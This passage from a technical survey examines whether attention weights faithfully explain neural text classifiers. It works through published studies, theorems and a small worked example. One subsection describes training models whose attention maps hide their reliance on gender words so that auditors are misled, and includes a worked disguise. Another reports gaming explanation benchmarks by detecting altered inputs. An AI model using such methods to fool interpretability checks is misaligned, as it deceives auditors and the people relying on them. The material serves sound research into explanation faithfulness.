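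In Jain and Wallace's best-known example, the original attention weights for a negative film review concentrate on "waste" and the adversarial weights on "was". With either set of weights, the model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, and that a heat map of either set of weights is misleading.

Because the prediction was so confident, the search could accept even more sets of attention weights than the algebra suggests. The sigmoid, which turns scores into probabilities, gives a probability of 0.01 for a score of about −4.6 and stays within 0.01 of that for every score below about −3.9. The adversarial weights therefore only had to keep the score below about −3.9, rather than reproduce it.

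However, changing the weights did change the prediction when the model inferred from a patient's record that the patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think that a few telltale tokens determine the prediction in these cases. They also acknowledge that adversarial weights might be improbable given the model's attention parameters, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

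Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that some alternative weights gave the same prediction, since an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number.

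They proposed four tests on the binary classification datasets. In the first, they trained the BiLSTM with uniform weights, which amounts to removing attention. The F1 score hardly dropped on the two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so they excluded both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points. For diabetes, the weights on negative cases varied so much between runs that the adversarial differences looked less remarkable.

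In the third test, a diagnostic network scored each word without seeing its neighbours, then averaged the scores using attention weights supplied from outside. This is close to the single-layer classifier with its attention weights supplied by another model. The table gives the F1 scores for this test and for the uniform test. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and anemia is a second diagnosis from hospital records.

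| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
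| Diagnostic network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary and capture something about the importance of words that doesn't depend on one model. That seems right, but the result is evidence that the weights are useful, not that they faithfully explain the BiLSTM's prediction. The BiLSTM computes its weights from the whole review, so they can carry some of the information it has extracted from the review, whether or not its own prediction depends on the highlighted words.

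The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. The loss for each text was

(difference in predictions) − λ × (divergence between the two sets of attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more value on different attention. Such models exist. On IMDb, one had an F1 score of 0.905 with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights. Pushing the divergence to 0.691, almost no overlap, lowered the score only to 0.888, still above the BiLSTM with uniform weights. For diabetes the cost was higher, with an F1 score of 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. At a given divergence, the trained adversaries changed the predictions more than the text-by-text search had, so Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the original result exaggerated. But they agree that it should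 give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of a prediction.

They also argue that the answer depends on what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible, finding a second one doesn't count against the first, and the way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they find it plausible. They accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness makes sense if the aim is to understand how the model as a whole gets from input to output.

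### Clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the first set of experiments in a clinical setting, where a misleading explanation could do real harm. They used notes from intensive care and from hip and knee surgery to predict readmission, death within a year, 25 kinds of acute condition, and surgical complications. The average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49 for the BiLSTM, and between 0.55 and 0.89 for an encoder that keeps words separate. For every type of encoder, including the one that keeps words separate, different weights left the prediction unchanged in a clear majority of cases.

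Adding attention to the BiLSTM improved its performance on these tasks. For predicting mortality, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, rose from 0.74 to 0.83, and the gains on the other tasks were similar. This weakens the objection here that attention explains nothing when a model doesn't need it, although the comparison was with a BiLSTM without attention, not one with uniform attention weights.

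In a new experiment, Jain and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with weights from a logistic regression on word counts, taking the absolute value of each word's coefficient and applying a softmax over the text. In a trained model, this swap lowered the mortality figure from 0.83 to 0.80 and raised the knee surgery figure from 0.79 to 0.81. Models trained with the fixed weights from the start did about as well as those with learned attention, even though the two sets of weights often differed considerably. These models evidently needed some way to emphasise relevant words in notes that run to thousands of tokens, but more than one set of weights worked.

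### Tokens that a recurrent network has already mixed

Most of the models in this dispute had a recurrent network below the attention layer, which makes it easier to change the weights without changing the prediction. If the hidden state at "was" contains the evidence from "waste", the two positions have similar value scores, so moving weight from one to the other has little effect on the prediction, and so does shuffling the weights.

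In the single-layer classifier, by contrast, shuffling the attention weights can change the prediction when the text is short and its value scores vary. Shuffling head 1's weights in the four-word review gives outputs from −0.88 to +0.36, and four of the twelve distinct arrangements turn the output positive. An adversary trained on this architecture couldn't move the evidence from "questionable" to "the", because no earlier layer mixes information between words.

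A retrained model could still change the scale. Suppose it halves the weight of "questionable" in head 1 to 0.15, doubles its value score to −4, and gives the spare weight to "the". The weights are now 0.25, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10, and every contribution is unchanged. In other reviews the match would be less exact, because the spare weight would go to other words, but in a long window one word's share hardly affects the rest. Two such models would have the same contributions but different heat maps, which is a reason to compare models by their contributions rather than their weights.

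So the poor correlations that Jain and Wallace found with the BiLSTM are weak evidence about a pure attention layer, and their average encoder gave much better correlations. But the non-uniqueness of the weights follows from counting equations, so it holds with or without a recurrent network.

### A cause and the only possible account

Different attention weights can give the same prediction, and whether this disqualifies the actual weights as an explanation depends on what one wants from them. The alternative weights describe a computation that the model could have performed but didn't, so they are no reason to doubt the actual weights as a record of what it computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one, which they summarise as "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity".

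The actual weights have a causal role, because the output stays the same only when changes to them cancel out. Moving 0.10 of the weight in head 1 from "questionable" to "the" raises the head's output from −0.40 to −0.20. The alternative in the first table also takes 0.10 off "questionable", but it cancels the effect by taking the weight off "popular" and "menu", which had been raising the output.

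Naim and Asher hold explanations to a stricter standard. They think a faithful explanation must support the claim that different weights would have led to a different prediction, and that non-unique weights can't support it. They allow that the problem may be harmless in text classification, where a film review can contain several passages that would each be enough for a favourable verdict, which philosophers call overdetermination. Two different sets of weights may then each pick out a sufficient reason. "Was" and "waste" are hardly a case of this, because "was" doesn't indicate how good a film is. The more likely explanation is that the BiLSTM mixes information between words.

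Later writers mostly take a position between the two sides. Sarpong and Commey write that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter treat attention as one plausible hypothesis. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, calls the debate ongoing and cites Vashishth and colleagues' objection that the early studies covered too narrow a range of tasks. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) adds that these studies mostly examined encoder models used for classification, which is a limitation for research on text generators but not for the classifier here.

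*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, describes the original claim as "refined rather than overturned" and reports its own test. Attention correlated with the measured effect of interventions in one test condition (0.62) but not in another (−0.28, not statistically significant), although the attention maps were numerically stable in both. The same mechanism can evidently be a good guide on one task and a poor one on another, and the stability of its maps doesn't indicate which is the case.

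Because different attention weights can give the same prediction, a prediction is not enough to infer where the model put its weight. A model's heat map also cannot be treated as a fact about the task, since another model may make nearly the same predictions with different attention. For the single-layer classifier, though, the possible explanations of an output differ less than their heat maps suggest. With the example's value scores, every set of weights that gives −0.40 in head 1 has "questionable" as the only word that lowers the output, by at least 0.40. The actual weights are needed to determine how much "popular" and "menu" raised it.

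## What training makes the heads attend to

Many sets of attention weights can give the same output, but training arrives at only one of them. A single training step on a single head shows when that set will favour predictive words. Suppose that a review's label y is +1 or −1 and that the loss is log(1 + exp(−y f)), which for two classes is the same as cross-entropy. If we treat each token's match and value score as free to vary, gradient descent changes them in proportion to

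match of token t: y α_t (s_t − f_i)

value score of token t: y α_t

The first formula moves weight towards tokens whose value scores lie further in the direction of the label than the head's current output. For head 1 of the four-word review, whose output is −0.40, it gives:

| Token | Weight | Value score | Change in match if the label is negative | Change in match if the label is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
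| the | 0.10 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| popular | 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| questionable | 0.30 | −2 | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| menu | 0.10 | 1 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

With a negative label, "questionable" is the only word whose match rises. The formula depends entirely on the model's current value scores, so if they were all equal, as they nearly are before training, no match would change. The value scores change from the first step, because each occurrence of a word raises its score in a positive review and lowers it in a negative one. So the value scores have to become informative before the attention weights can.

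### Values first, attention second

In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) proposed a two-stage account of training for recurrent networks with one attention layer. Early in training, the attention weights are close to uniform, and the model learns which words go with which label from how often they occur together. Attention then moves to the words that the model already associates with the correct label.

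To test the first stage, they trained a copy of each model with its attention frozen at uniform weights. They then scored each position by the probability the frozen model would assign to the correct label if all its attention weight were on that position. In 53% of IMDb reviews, the word with the highest weight in a normally trained model was among the top 5% of positions by this score, compared with 5% by chance. On single sentences from film reviews, the figure was 20%, compared with 8% by chance. The frozen model never learned where to attend, so its values alone identify many of the words that attract weight in a normal model, but far from all.

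They tested the second stage by making the first one fail. A model had to copy its input, and every training sequence was a reordering of the same 40 words. Every input word therefore occurred equally often with every output word, so counting could not show which words matched. From some random starting points, the model never learned the task. When each sequence instead used 40 words from a pool of 60, it learned every time. A single attention head can express the solution in both cases, so the failures came from training.

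The same task suggests one reason for using several heads. Snell and colleagues sorted starting points by whether a single head starting there learned to copy. A model whose eight heads all had bad starting points failed, but one good starting point among the eight was usually enough. If classifiers behave similarly, a trained model may contain heads whose attention patterns mostly reflect a bad starting point.

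Their account assumes that the evidence from a word stays at that word's position. When they trained a recurrent network for too long under uniform attention, the evidence for a keyword ended up mainly at the last position of the text. That can't happen in the single-layer classifier, so their account should fit this classifier better than the models it was written for.

### From word counts to selected words

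In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved theorems about both stages for a model close to the classifier here. Their model has one head and no position vectors. A word's match is the dot product of its embedding with a trained query, and its value score is the dot product of the same embedding with a fixed vector r of length 1. Training changes only the query and the embeddings.

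The first theorem concerns a single step of gradient descent from small random starting values. For each word w, define its signed frequency as

φ_w = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (all tokens in the dataset)

After a step of size η, the word's embedding is approximately

new e_w ≈ old e_w + (η/2) φ_w r

At the start of training, all matches are near zero, so each of the T tokens in a text has a weight of about 1/T. The output is also near zero, where the logistic loss has a slope of one half. Each occurrence of a word therefore adds the same small multiple of r to the word's embedding, with the sign of the text's label. The query hardly changes in this step.

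A signed frequency measures how common a word is as well as how well it predicts the label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens each:

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Signed frequency | Difference as a share of the word's occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questionable | 10 | 40 | −0.0003 | −0.60 |
| dreadful | 0 | 5 | −0.00005 | −1.00 |
| the | 3,100 | 3,000 | +0.001 | +0.02 |

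After one step, "the" would have the largest value score of the three words and "dreadful" the smallest, although "dreadful" predicts the class perfectly in this dataset and "the" is nearly useless.

In the second stage, Wu and colleagues fix the embeddings after that step and train only the query, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). They make the strong assumption that each text contains exactly one relevant word, which occurs only in texts of one class, and that every other word occurs equally often in both classes. Under this assumption, the query's length grows without limit. If its direction converges, the relevant word in each text has the highest match with the query, or ties for it. As the query grows, the gaps between matches grow too, so the softmax drives the weight of every word with a lower match towards zero.

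The limiting direction is also a maximum-margin solution. It is the direction of the shortest query that keeps the same words on top and scores each of them at least 1 higher than the others in its text. This query has to match both favourable and unfavourable words, even though their embeddings moved in opposite directions along r. Wu and colleagues therefore expect it to be nearly perpendicular to r and to pick out relevant words by the random parts of their embeddings. This also helps explain why attention weights don't show whether a word is favourable or unfavourable.

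Under the theorem, some irrelevant words may still share the top match. Wu and colleagues prove that not all irrelevant words can, and that none do if the query that selects only relevant words achieves a clearly larger margin than any alternative. They expect this when all relevant words have the same signed frequency.

The conditions require embeddings far too large to be practical. Even two texts of two tokens each require embeddings with more than 10^44 numbers. For the first step alone, even with the largest possible signed frequency, 1, the bound is smaller than the effect it describes only when embeddings have more than about 234,000 numbers. The case for applying the result to real models therefore rests mainly on the experiments, in which Wu and colleagues trained all the embeddings to convergence.

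The synthetic texts had 256 tokens, of which an average of about 13 came from predictive groups. The weakest group favoured one class by only 55% to 45%. This breaks the theory's assumption of one perfectly predictive word per text, but value scores still separated favourable from unfavourable words, and matches were still higher for more predictive words of either kind, as the theory describes. Scatter plots for IMDb and Yelp reviews showed a similar pattern. The pattern also appeared in a two-layer model, which fitted the training data much better, with a loss of about 10^−5 instead of 10^−1.

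However, before training on the reviews, Wu and colleagues removed punctuation, stop words such as "the", and tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times. The plots therefore leave out the tokens most likely to become attention sinks and those whose frequency and predictiveness differ most. Their horizontal axis also shows the difference as a share of the word's occurrences (the last column of the table above) rather than the theorem's signed frequency.

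On this account, a high weight partly reflects the training set. "Bad" in "the service is not bad" receives a high weight because of how often it occurred with each label in thousands of other reviews. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only these frequencies, not relations between words.

### Weak signals in long texts

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied informative tokens that barely stand out, a harder case than words in a vocabulary, which are easy to tell apart. Each example consists of L random vectors. In a positive example, R of them also contain a fixed signal vector multiplied by a strength θ, at positions that change between examples. Negative examples are pure noise. One of their illustrations is a scan in which a few patches may show a lesion.

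A classifier that averages all the vectors dilutes the signal to θR/L, while the noise along the signal direction shrinks only to 1/√L. The signal must therefore grow with √L to remain detectable. With a well-chosen query, an attention head can give the informative vectors more weight before averaging, and Barnfield and colleagues prove that the test error then vanishes even if the signal grows only with log L. Ignoring constants, increasing L from 256 to 65,536 tokens raises the required signal strength from 16 to 256 for plain averaging, but only from about 5.5 to 11 for attention.

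That result concerns the best possible query. For trained queries, they prove that two gradient steps are enough to partly align the query with the hidden signal, in a limit where the number of examples and the size of the vectors grow together. The head then gives informative tokens extra weight. Here the weights are a fair guide to the classification because the classifier could not find such a weak signal without them.

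But this holds only for positive examples. A negative example contains no signal, and its weights must still sum to 1, so they go to whichever noise vectors best match the query. A heat map of a healthy scan would therefore also have bright patches. The same can happen with text when one class is defined by the absence of something, such as the messages without abuse that make up most of what an abuse filter reads.

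### Mislabelled examples

As the table at the start of this section shows, if someone had wrongly marked the four-word review as positive, training would lower the match of "questionable", the word that carries the evidence, and raise the matches of the other three. One such review among thousands has little effect, but a model with enough free parameters can learn to shift attention away from the evidence in just the mislabelled texts.

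*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies examples that each have one signal token, which indicates the true class, and one or more noise tokens unrelated to it. A small fraction of the training labels are wrong. The paper proves that after only two steps of gradient descent, the model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still have close to zero error on new, correctly labelled examples. This is known as benign overfitting. The model does this by putting its attention weight on noise tokens in the mislabelled examples and using them to reproduce the wrong label.

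With two tokens per example and the weakest signal it allows, the theorem guarantees the noise token at least 97% of the attention weight in every mislabelled example. In correctly labelled examples, even the more favourable version of the theorem guarantees the signal token only 50%, which is what uniform attention would give it.

The proof also requires the vectors' dimension to be much larger than the square of the number of training examples. For the 20,000 reviews used by Lopardo and colleagues, that would mean over 400 million dimensions, but their embeddings have 128. In the theorem, each example also has its own random noise, whereas reviews share a vocabulary. The closest equivalent to that noise in text is probably a rare word, such as the name of an actor who appears in a single mislabelled review.

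Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, isolated the role of attention by fixing the final layer and training only the matches. Their examples contain one strongly relevant token, some weakly relevant ones, and noise. One of the weak tokens is confusing, because it points to the wrong class. In simulations with 20 training examples of eight tokens each and a 20% chance of a wrong label, the outcome depended on the length of the signal vector and the number of dimensions over which the noise spreads:

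| Signal length | Dimensions | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Where the weight goes in mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | the relevant token |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | the confusing token |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | the confusing token or pure noise |

In the first case, the model ignores the wrong labels, and its training accuracy of 0.80 matches the expected share of correct labels. In the second, it fits the wrong labels without losing test accuracy. In Sakamoto and Sato's analysis, training on a mislabelled example first shifts attention away from the relevant token, then concentrates it on the confusing one. They also prove that in this regime the model can fit its training data long before it does well on new data, because the signal takes exponentially longer to learn.

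Sakamoto and Sato looked for the same regimes in pre-trained models by retraining only the last attention layer with 10% of the labels wrong. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, the model fitted its training data completely at every training set size, while test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000. They interpreted this as harmful overfitting. They measured losses and accuracies, not attention weights, so the results are only indirect evidence that real models select noise tokens.

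The problem doesn't show up in test accuracy, which is perfect in the second row of the table. It is safer to read heat maps of texts that the model did not train on. A strange heat map on a training example may reflect the example's label more than the model, and could be a reason to check that label.

### Optimal predictions with uniform attention

In the cases so far, the weights single out the wrong tokens. Weights can also single out no tokens, even in a model that makes the best possible predictions. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) gives an exact example, although its subject is patch decoding in vision Transformers, whose tokens are image patches. Patch decoding applies the classification layer, normally used only on the [CLS] token, to every patch and maps the resulting scores.

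Schaffer and colleagues found that it depends on the model whether the patches showing an object score highest for its class, as many researchers expect. The object outscored the background in 98.4% of images in ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier, but in only 2.0% in CLIP-B/16, which learned from pairs of images and captions.

To prove that accuracy doesn't settle the matter, they constructed a single-layer Transformer for a toy task. The image is a row of N numbers. One of them, at a random position, comes from a bell curve that depends on the class, and the rest are background. The best possible classifier computes, for each position n and class i, a quantity exp(ψ_i,n) that is proportional to how much more likely the number is under class i than under the background. It then adds these up over the positions. The construction does this in three steps:

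- The embedding of each patch contains a constant 1, followed by exp(ψ_i,n) for every class. The [CLS] embedding is a 1 followed by zeros.
- The queries and keys use only the constant. Every match is therefore 1, and each of the N + 1 tokens gets a weight of exactly 1/(N + 1).
- The value matrix multiplies by (N + 1)c, where c is an adjustable constant. The average becomes c times the sum over all positions, and the final layer divides by c, takes the logarithm and adds a constant for each class.

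The predictions are optimal and do not depend on c, but the patch-decoding map does. On average, it favours the object when c is positive and the background when c is −1 or lower, and it becomes flat as the magnitude of c grows. The attention map is completely flat in all of these versions.

Suppose four patches hold the numbers 0.2, −0.5, 4 and 0.3, the background has mean 0 and the object mean 4, and both have a variance of 1. Then ψ = 4z − 8 for a patch with number z. The third patch has a value of e^8, about 2,981, and the other three add up to about 0.002. All the weights are 0.20, but the third patch supplies more than 99.9999% of the sum. The information about importance is entirely in the values, and a table of contributions would recover it.

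Schaffer and colleagues chose these parameters by hand and used an embedding that already does the difficult part. They present the construction as proof that such solutions exist and do not claim that training would find them. They also note that the toy model has one attention block and needs more embedding dimensions than classes.

A similar argument applies to text. Take a classifier with one head and no position vectors, and let m_t be the match of token t. Its output is

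f = Σ_t exp(m_t) s_t / Σ_t exp(m_t)

The denominator is always positive, so the predicted class depends only on the numerator. If we set every match to zero and multiply each value score by exp(m_t), the numerator stays the same. The new model has uniform attention and gives every text the same class as the original. In head 1 of the four-word review, the value scores become 0, 1, −6 and 1, and every weight becomes 0.25. The output changes from −0.40 to −1, and the class is still negative.

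Match can also be partly traded for value score. Doubling the exponential for "questionable" and halving its value score raises its weight in that head from 0.30 to 0.46 and lowers the weight of "popular" from 0.50 to 0.38. "Questionable" now has the highest weight in the heat map, but no text changes class.

This exchange requires embeddings that can give each word any match score and any value score, as they can in Wu and colleagues' model. It is no longer exact if the model has position vectors or several heads, whose denominators differ. It can't be made in Barnfield and colleagues' classifier, which works on raw vectors and has no embedding table to adjust.

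In their synthetic experiment, Wu and colleagues drew the words of each text independently, given its label, so the best possible rule adds up one fixed number per word. Uniform attention can compute that rule exactly, so the task did not require the models to give predictive words more weight. The models learned to do so because of gradient descent and the small random starting values.

### Different attention on the same task

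If the training process determines the pattern, changing the process should change the pattern even when the task stays the same. Three studies of small Transformers found such differences. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) used documents in which words from the same topic tend to occur together. A Transformer can encode a topic by giving its words more similar embeddings or by assigning higher attention weights between them. Someone who looked only at the attention could miss topics that the embeddings had captured.

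In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) studied several tasks, including counting how often each token occurs in a sequence. The same small architecture could learn to count with attention weights that depend on either the positions or the identities of the tokens. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, the best solution switched from using position to using identity once there was enough training data.

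Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small changes in the architecture settings or starting values led the networks to learn different algorithms. One relies on attention that varies with the input, and the other works with constant attention.

None of these tasks is sentiment classification, and two need interactions between tokens that a single [CLS] query cannot provide. They still show that an attention pattern from one training run is weak evidence about how a task must be solved.

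### Attention trained to mislead

Whoever trains the model can also choose the attention pattern. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) marked certain words as impermissible, such as words that indicate gender in a model that predicts a person's occupation. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the total attention weight on those words. The models learned to give the words very little weight but still relied on them, with little loss of accuracy. Study participants who saw the resulting heat maps came to believe that a gender-biased model did not use gender.

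The penalty here hides specific evidence from the attention map, which is what a developer would want in order to pass an audit. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, discussed earlier, only had to produce a map that differed from an existing one.

The exchange between match and value score is one way to do this in a single layer. To bring the weight of "questionable" in head 1 from 0.30 down to 0.01 without changing the class of any text, its value score has to go from −2 to about −85:

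| Token | Original weight | Disguised weight | Disguised value score | Disguised contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| popular | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.2 | +0.14 |
| questionable | 0.30 | 0.01 | −85 | −0.85 |
| menu | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1 | +0.14 |

A heat map of the disguised weights would suggest that the review is favourable and that its classification hardly depends on "questionable". The disguise is immediately visible in the contributions and in the value score of "questionable", which is 85 times as large as any other. In a deeper or recurrent model, the evidence can move to the position of a permitted word before attention is applied, and then no single number would stand out.

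### When the weights are a better guide

In a single layer, ranking the words of a text by attention weight gives the same order as ranking them by size of contribution if the words have the same order by match as by size of value score. Both quantities are in the head's look-up table, so one can check this for each head before showing anyone a heat map. Head 1 of the example fails the check because "popular" has the highest match but only the third-largest value score. The trained models of Wu and colleagues would come much closer to passing, since both quantities tended to grow with how well a word predicts the label.

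Such agreement is more likely when each text contains a few words that consistently go with one label, and when both classes have words of their own, so that the heads can give weight to an informative word in every text. Accurate labels also make it more likely. If roughly 10% of the labels are wrong and the model still reaches 100% accuracy on its training set, it has memorised the errors, possibly through its attention.

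Limiting the value scores during training makes it harder for them to compensate for changes in the attention weights. Sakamoto and Sato's fixed final layer prevents this compensation entirely when the token vectors are fixed too, as they are when someone retrains only the attention of an existing model. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step and is part of the AdamW optimiser that Lopardo and colleagues used, probably discourages a value score like −85 but still allows milder compensation. An extra loss term that depends on the attention weights is a reason for suspicion, even if it is meant to make the heat maps look sensible, because the weights then no longer depend only on what helps the classification.

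## Experiments that remove tokens or heads

In a heat map of average attention, "popular" ranks highest of the four words in the review. Setting its weight to zero in both heads and rescaling the other weights moves the output from −0.275 to −0.667, further into the negative class. If the heat map explained the classification, removing "popular" should have made the model less sure that the review is negative. Experimenters test explanations of trained models in the same way, by removing the tokens or heads that an explanation marks as important and recording the effect on the decision.

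### Counting removals until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on 24 text classifiers that sort questions by topic or predict the rating of a review. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classification layer. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurs in training. The test is fairly lenient because it checks only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers have transformed the words.

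Serrano and Smith first removed only the highest attention weight. They tested models that attend to whole sentences and have a recurrent network underneath. In 8% to 12% of texts, removing the highest weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence's weight did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed it. They found this surprising because these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer, though they note that a text may contain several sentences, any one of which is enough to determine its class.

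They then removed items one at a time until the decision flipped, and compared four orders of removal: by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of weight and gradient, and at random. A good ranking should need few removals. The attention order usually needed fewer than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder below the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

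The other eight models had no encoder, so they are the closest to the single-layer classifier. Their decisions flipped after far fewer removals. Attention did about as well as the gradient or better, and the product of the two was often better still.

It is easy to explain why the product works for a classifier with one head and two classes. In that case it ranks tokens, as Grad-SAM does, by how much they contribute to the predicted class. Rescaling after a removal multiplies the remaining sum by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. The decision therefore flips as soon as the removed contributions add up to more than the output, so removing the largest ones first always finds the smallest set that flips it. Serrano and Smith compared rankings because searching all subsets of a long text is infeasible, but this simple case requires no search.

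With several heads the guarantee fails, because each head has its own rescaling factor, but removing words in order of contribution still works well in the example. "Questionable" is removed first, and the decision flips. In order of average weight, three of the four words must be removed before it flips. The output is −0.667 after removing "popular", −1.25 after also removing "the", and +1 after also removing "questionable".

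None of Serrano and Smith's models had multi-head attention, so their figures don't show how well a merged heat map would do.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Flip counts ignore changes in confidence that leave the class intact. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets on which people have marked the supporting evidence, use two measures that record those changes. Let p(x) be the probability of the originally predicted class and r the set of tokens that an explanation picks out:

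comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence without the chosen tokens. Low sufficiency is good, because it means those tokens alone preserve the model's confidence. To score a ranking of tokens, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The four-word review has a probability of 0.568 of being negative, if the sigmoid converts the output to a probability. Explanations that consist of a single word score as follows, with removal by zeroing and rescaling:

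| Chosen word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| popular | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| questionable | 0.13 | −0.31 |

"Questionable" is better on both measures. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues scored rankings for a classifier built from BERT, a recurrent network and one attention layer. They also measured agreement with the human annotations by the area under the precision-recall curve:

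| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention agreed best with people but scored lowest of the three methods on comprehensiveness, though still well above chance. LIME agreed with people hardly more than the random ranking did, yet it came first on both measures of faithfulness. This is consistent with DeYoung and colleagues' interpretation that attention is more plausible than faithful in this model. They attribute the general problem with attention's faithfulness to encoders that mix the words before attention, so the result is little evidence about a layer without such an encoder.

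### Altered texts and the training data

Both measures depend on the model's output for texts with pieces missing, so they face the objection mentioned earlier, that confidence may fall just because the input is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree with this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the cause is not in doubt for a given trained model, because only the input changed. They object instead that the output on such an input depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect, such as the random starting values of the weights.

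They illustrate it with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a [MASK] token produces an input that never appeared in this training. The model's output for that input depends largely on its initial weights and training settings, but every explanation of this kind subtracts that output from the original prediction.

The size of the problem depends on how the tokens are removed. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the model. Accuracy fell least when they masked attention to a token, so that it got no weight, or replaced the token with [MASK]. On film-review sentences, setting the removed tokens' embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using [MASK] did. Deleting the tokens from the text lowered RoBERTa's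 accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than masking attention did.

They prefer to fix this by changing the training. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with tokens missing. It also lowered comprehensiveness scores, by as much as 24 points for one explanation search method. A good part of the higher scores for ordinary models evidently came from their reaction to unfamiliar input. The drawback is that the method has to be chosen before training, because retraining a finished classifier produces a different one, and the explanations then apply to the new classifier.

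Hase and colleagues also discuss two alternatives. ROAR retrains the model on texts without the supposedly important tokens, but it can evaluate explanations only in large sets. EVAL-X trains a separate model to do the evaluation, so its results may not apply to the original model.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can exploit the same weakness on purpose. Adding a procedure that detects the kind of input raised the comprehensiveness of attention on a dataset of clinical trial reports from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score stayed at 58.2. The same procedure raised the comprehensiveness of random token scores from 0.05 to 0.65, which is higher than that of attention. A high score is therefore weak evidence if the model's developer knew about the test.

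The single-layer classifier is less affected by these problems if tokens are removed by masking their attention. Its output is then an average of value scores that the remaining words already had, with no untrained embedding involved. But averages over few words are more extreme than averages over many. With "questionable" alone, the output is −2 and the probability of the negative class is 0.88, much higher than for the full review. Any short selection with one strong word therefore has an advantage on sufficiency, and comparisons are fair only between selections of the same length.

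### Removing and replacing heads

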